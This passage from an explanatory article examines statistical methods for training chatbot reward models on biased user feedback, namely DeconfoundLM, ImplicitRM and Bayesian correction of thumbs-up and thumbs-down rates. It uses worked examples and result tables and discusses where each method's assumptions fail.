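| Gloomy | 0.2 | −1.10 | 0.090 | 0.2 |

The 0.1 is hard to estimate because popular stories also have gloomier headlines, so comparing them with unpopular ones would give too low a figure. Loghmani used an instrumental variable, or instrument, something that shifts the confounder but affects the result in no other way. The paper doesn't name the instrument, but region would qualify in this simulation. Stories about East Coast teams are on average 2 points more popular than those about West Coast teams. If headlines in the two regions are equally cheerful, the East Coast stories score 0.2 higher on average, which means that each point of popularity adds 0.1 to the score.

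Loghmani then had each trained model write headlines for 3,000 new stories.

| What the model learned from | Average sentiment, popularity unrelated to sentiment | Average sentiment, entangled | Headlines naming an East Coast team, entangled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example headlines only | 0.476 | 0.476 | 613 |
| Uncorrected scores | 0.727 | 0.493 | 1,119 |
| Scores, with popularity as an extra input | 0.822 | 0.521 | 808 |
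| DeconfoundLM | 0.842 | 0.850 | 490 |
| True sentiment plus noise | 0.881 | 0.881 | 466 |

In the entangled case, uncorrected training barely improved sentiment and nearly doubled the mentions of East Coast teams. DeconfoundLM performed almost as well as the model trained directly on sentiment. Giving the reward model each team's popularity worked much less well.

The result depends on a valid instrument. Suppose East Coast headlines scored another 0.1 higher because people in that region click more on everything. The same calculation would then give 0.15 per point of popularity, and no one could detect the error from the log alone. The method also assumes that the confounder's effect adds to the effect of the text. If a popular team doubled the clicks on every headline, subtracting a fixed amount would not remove its influence.

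This method is hard to apply to most problems with chatbot feedback. Nie and colleagues found that a user's earlier mood affected predictions of thumbs-up marks at Meta, but logs don't normally record mood, so the method has no measure of it to subtract.

### What silence means

A user who copies a chatbot's answer probably found it useful, but one who doesn't may have disliked it or may have been satisfied and moved on. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, point out that not copying also means different things in different conversations. People often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy casual chat, however much they enjoyed it.

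Their method, ImplicitRM, describes feedback as a product:

recorded feedback = approval × readiness to respond

Each factor is 1 or 0, which gives four groups of cases.

| | User approves | User doesn't approve |
|---|---|---|
| User is ready to respond | Copies the answer | Silence |
| User isn't ready to respond | Silence | Silence |

ImplicitRM trains two models at once. From the text of the prompt and answer, one predicts the probability of approval, a, and the other predicts the probability of readiness to respond, t. For an answer that nobody copied, the chance that the user approved anyway is

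w = a × (1 − t) / (1 − a × t)

For a copied answer, w is 1. The approval model then learns by minimizing the average of

−[w × ln(a) + (1 − w) × ln(1 − a)]

This is the usual penalty for wrong yes-or-no predictions, except that a silent user counts as partly approving and partly disapproving. If a is 80% and t is 25%, for example, w is 75%. Treating all silence as disapproval would set w to zero. The readiness model learns the same way, and the method recalculates the weights as both models improve.

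The researchers compared ImplicitRM with 15 other training methods on three datasets of labelled chatbot answers. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the predictions explain, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Dataset | What the label measures | Silence treated as disapproval | IPS | Best rival | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness | 0.118 | 0.055 | 0.279 | 0.311 |
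| UltraFeedback | Overall quality | 0.146 | 0.148 | 0.475 | 0.521 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Severity of harm | 0.554 | 0.591 | 0.754 | 0.787 |

The researchers also used some of the reward models to train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. On HarmBench, a standard set of such requests, another language model classified 92.6% of answers as safe after training with ImplicitRM, compared with 83.8% after training with a reward model built by counting silence as disapproval.

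These tests used simulated feedback. The researchers took answers with known labels, recorded a random share of the approved ones as positive feedback, and hid the labels of the rest. Every approved answer in a dataset therefore had the same chance of receiving feedback, whatever the prompt. The results are good evidence that ImplicitRM can handle satisfied users who stay silent. They don't show that it can handle differences in users' readiness to give feedback, such as between factual questions and casual chat, which were the reason for modelling readiness separately.

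### Two explanations for one feedback rate

Suppose users copy 20% of a chatbot's answers to a certain kind of question. This could happen because 40% of users approve and half of those copy the answer, or because 80% approve and a quarter of those copy it. The log is the same in both cases, and ImplicitRM's updating rule would not favor either explanation.

| | 40% approve, 50% ready to respond | 80% approve, 25% ready to respond |
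|---|---|---|
| Answers copied | 20% | 20% |
| Silent users who approved (w) | 25% | 75% |
| Updated estimate of approval | 20% + (80% × 25%) = 40% | 20% + (80% × 75%) = 80% |

More data of the same kind would not help, because each explanation would keep producing the same pattern of feedback. Approval and readiness to respond are also interchangeable in the formulas, so a model in which 25% of users approve and 80% are ready to respond fits as well as one with the numbers swapped. The feedback cannot be used to tell which number is approval.

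Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased, but the theorem assumes that the estimated probabilities of the four groups are correct, and anyone who had those probabilities would already know how many silent users approved. The derivation also assumes that, for any given text, approval and readiness to respond are unrelated. This assumption would be false if users who loved an answer were more likely to react than those who found it acceptable.

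Extra assumptions can make it possible to calculate approval rates from feedback rates. If every kind of answer has the same response rate, and users always approve of at least one kind, then the feedback rate for that kind is the response rate. If that rate is 25%, a 20% feedback rate for another kind means 80% approval. Real conversations may not meet these conditions, but the simulated datasets came close, which may partly explain why so many methods did well on them.

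Follow-up messages provide more evidence than silence, because users sometimes complain or ask for a correction. Liu and colleagues labelled the feedback in 109 conversations and found it very common in longer ones. But they found that a model can get worse when developers simply train it to repeat replies that drew positive messages and avoid those that drew negative ones. People who keep talking to a chatbot are also a self-selected group.

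*CausalRM* (2026), by much of the team behind ImplicitRM, addresses users' tendency to rate answers they feel strongly about. It weights the ratings using inverse propensity scoring and also models mistakes in them. The weights can correct for differences in how often users rate different kinds of answers. They are much harder to estimate if satisfaction affects who responds, because the chance of a response then depends on opinions missing from the log.

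### Using outside knowledge of response rates

A thumbs-down button adds a record of dissatisfaction, but it also adds another unknown response rate. Suppose 1,000 conversations produce 40 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down marks. These two explanations fit equally well:

| Satisfied users | Share of satisfied users who respond | Share of dissatisfied users who respond | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
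| 40% | 10% | 10% | 40 | 60 |
| 80% | 5% | 30% | 40 | 60 |

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, address this by bringing in knowledge about how people use feedback buttons. Their aim is to estimate what share of a chatbot's answers are good, not to train a reward model. The key quantity is κ, the response rate of dissatisfied users divided by that of satisfied users. It gives

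odds that a user is satisfied = κ × (thumbs-up / thumbs-down)

If dissatisfied users are 2.5 times as likely to respond as satisfied users, the odds that a user in this example is satisfied are 2.5 × 40/60, or about 1.67, so 62.5% of users are satisfied.

An operator won't know κ exactly, so the method is Bayesian, meaning that it starts from a range of plausible values and combines them with the data. The analysis has four steps:

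1. Software groups conversations by topic.
2. The analyst states roughly how often satisfied users respond (about 7%) and how large κ is (about 2.5), with wide margins for both. The analyst makes no such assumption about the quality of the answers.
3. A statistical model estimates quality for each topic, borrowing information from other topics when feedback is sparse.
4. The analyst averages the topics in proportion to their share of all conversations, not their share of the feedback.

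To test the method, the Cisco researchers took 20,000 answers from UltraFeedback and counted an answer as good if GPT-4 had rated it at least 7 out of 10. They then simulated users whose response rates varied by topic and who were more likely to respond when dissatisfied. The table shows the error in the estimated share of good answers, in percentage points. The true share was about 62.5%.

| Largest possible κ in any topic | Raw average of the feedback | Correction for topic only | Correction with outside knowledge |
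|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 26.1 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 32.8 | 12.9 |

With outside knowledge, the error stayed between 4 and 13 points. The Bayesian models without it missed by 22 to 33 points when κ could reach 10. But outside knowledge can also increase the error. In the first row, satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond, and assuming a κ of about 2.5 made the estimate much worse than the raw average.

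The method is also imprecise. In 50 repeated simulations with κ of up to 10, the 95% intervals always contained the true share, but they were typically about 40 percentage points wide, too wide to show whether a new version of a chatbot was slightly better than the old one. Users in the main simulation gave feedback on 16.7% of answers, compared with the 0.5% to 5% that the researchers cite for real products, so a real estimate could be even less certain. The analysis also left out the 49% of answers that the topic software failed to place in any group.

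An estimate's fit to the feedback is weak evidence of its accuracy. The model that corrected only for topic predicted the feedback almost as well as the model that used outside knowledge, but its estimate was 26 points off the true share. Jeunen and London found the same weakness in the standard checks on recommender logs.

The source of the outside knowledge is therefore crucial. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that an operator can read it off a dashboard by assuming that about half of users are satisfied. Under that assumption, κ equals thumbs-down marks divided by thumbs-up marks. But with this value, the formula for the odds always gives 1, so the estimate for that period will be close to 50% whatever users think. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that the wide margins make the assumption harmless. The margins let the analyst admit uncertainty, but they add no information about how many users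 are satisfied.

The researchers also cite industry surveys in which the ratio of negative to positive feedback ranges from 1.5 to 6. Using those figures as κ in the example of 40 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down marks gives satisfaction rates from 50% to 80%. They advise operators to try different starting values and, where possible, to compare the result with a small set of conversations that people have judged, which would provide the missing information directly.

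### When different people ask different things

A chatbot can't learn what a particular person wants from an average, even an accurate one. A reward model has to predict preferences for new combinations of users, prompts and answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's conditions of overlap and no unrecorded confounders are especially hard to meet because users write their own prompts, and a user's aims influence both the prompt and the judgement of the answer.

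Suppose 80% of experts prefer short answers and 80% of beginners prefer long ones, whatever the subject. Suppose also that experts write 90% of the questions about programming and beginners write 90% of the questions about health.

| Subject | Prefer short answers in the log | Experts who prefer short answers | Beginners who prefer short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 74% | 80% | 20% |
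| Health | 26% | 80% | 20% |

A reward model given only the text will learn to favor short answers to programming questions and long answers to health questions. A beginner who asks about programming will then get an answer that suits experts. Correcting for missing ratings can't prevent this, because it would happen even if every user rated every answer they received.

If the log records which users are experts, a model can separate the effect of the person from the effect of the subject, because beginners ask one in ten programming questions. If beginners never asked about programming, the log would contain no evidence of what they want from such answers, and the model would have to assume that their preferences on other subjects carry over.

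Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show that ordinary reward models can fail when users' characteristics confound the data, and that models designed around causal assumptions can be more robust. They recommend targeted interventions in how developers collect preferences, because records of ordinary use have limits that a better training method can't remove. For example, a developer could ask some beginners to judge answers about programming.

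The same approach helps when some users give no feedback. A developer could pick 200 conversations at random and ask each user for a judgement. If 150 reply and 100 of them approve, the approval rate among all 200 must lie between 50%, if none of the other 50 approve, and 75%, if they all do. If 190 reply and 125 approve, the range narrows to 62.5% to 67.5%. In both cases, the developer doesn't have to assume anything about why some users did not reply.
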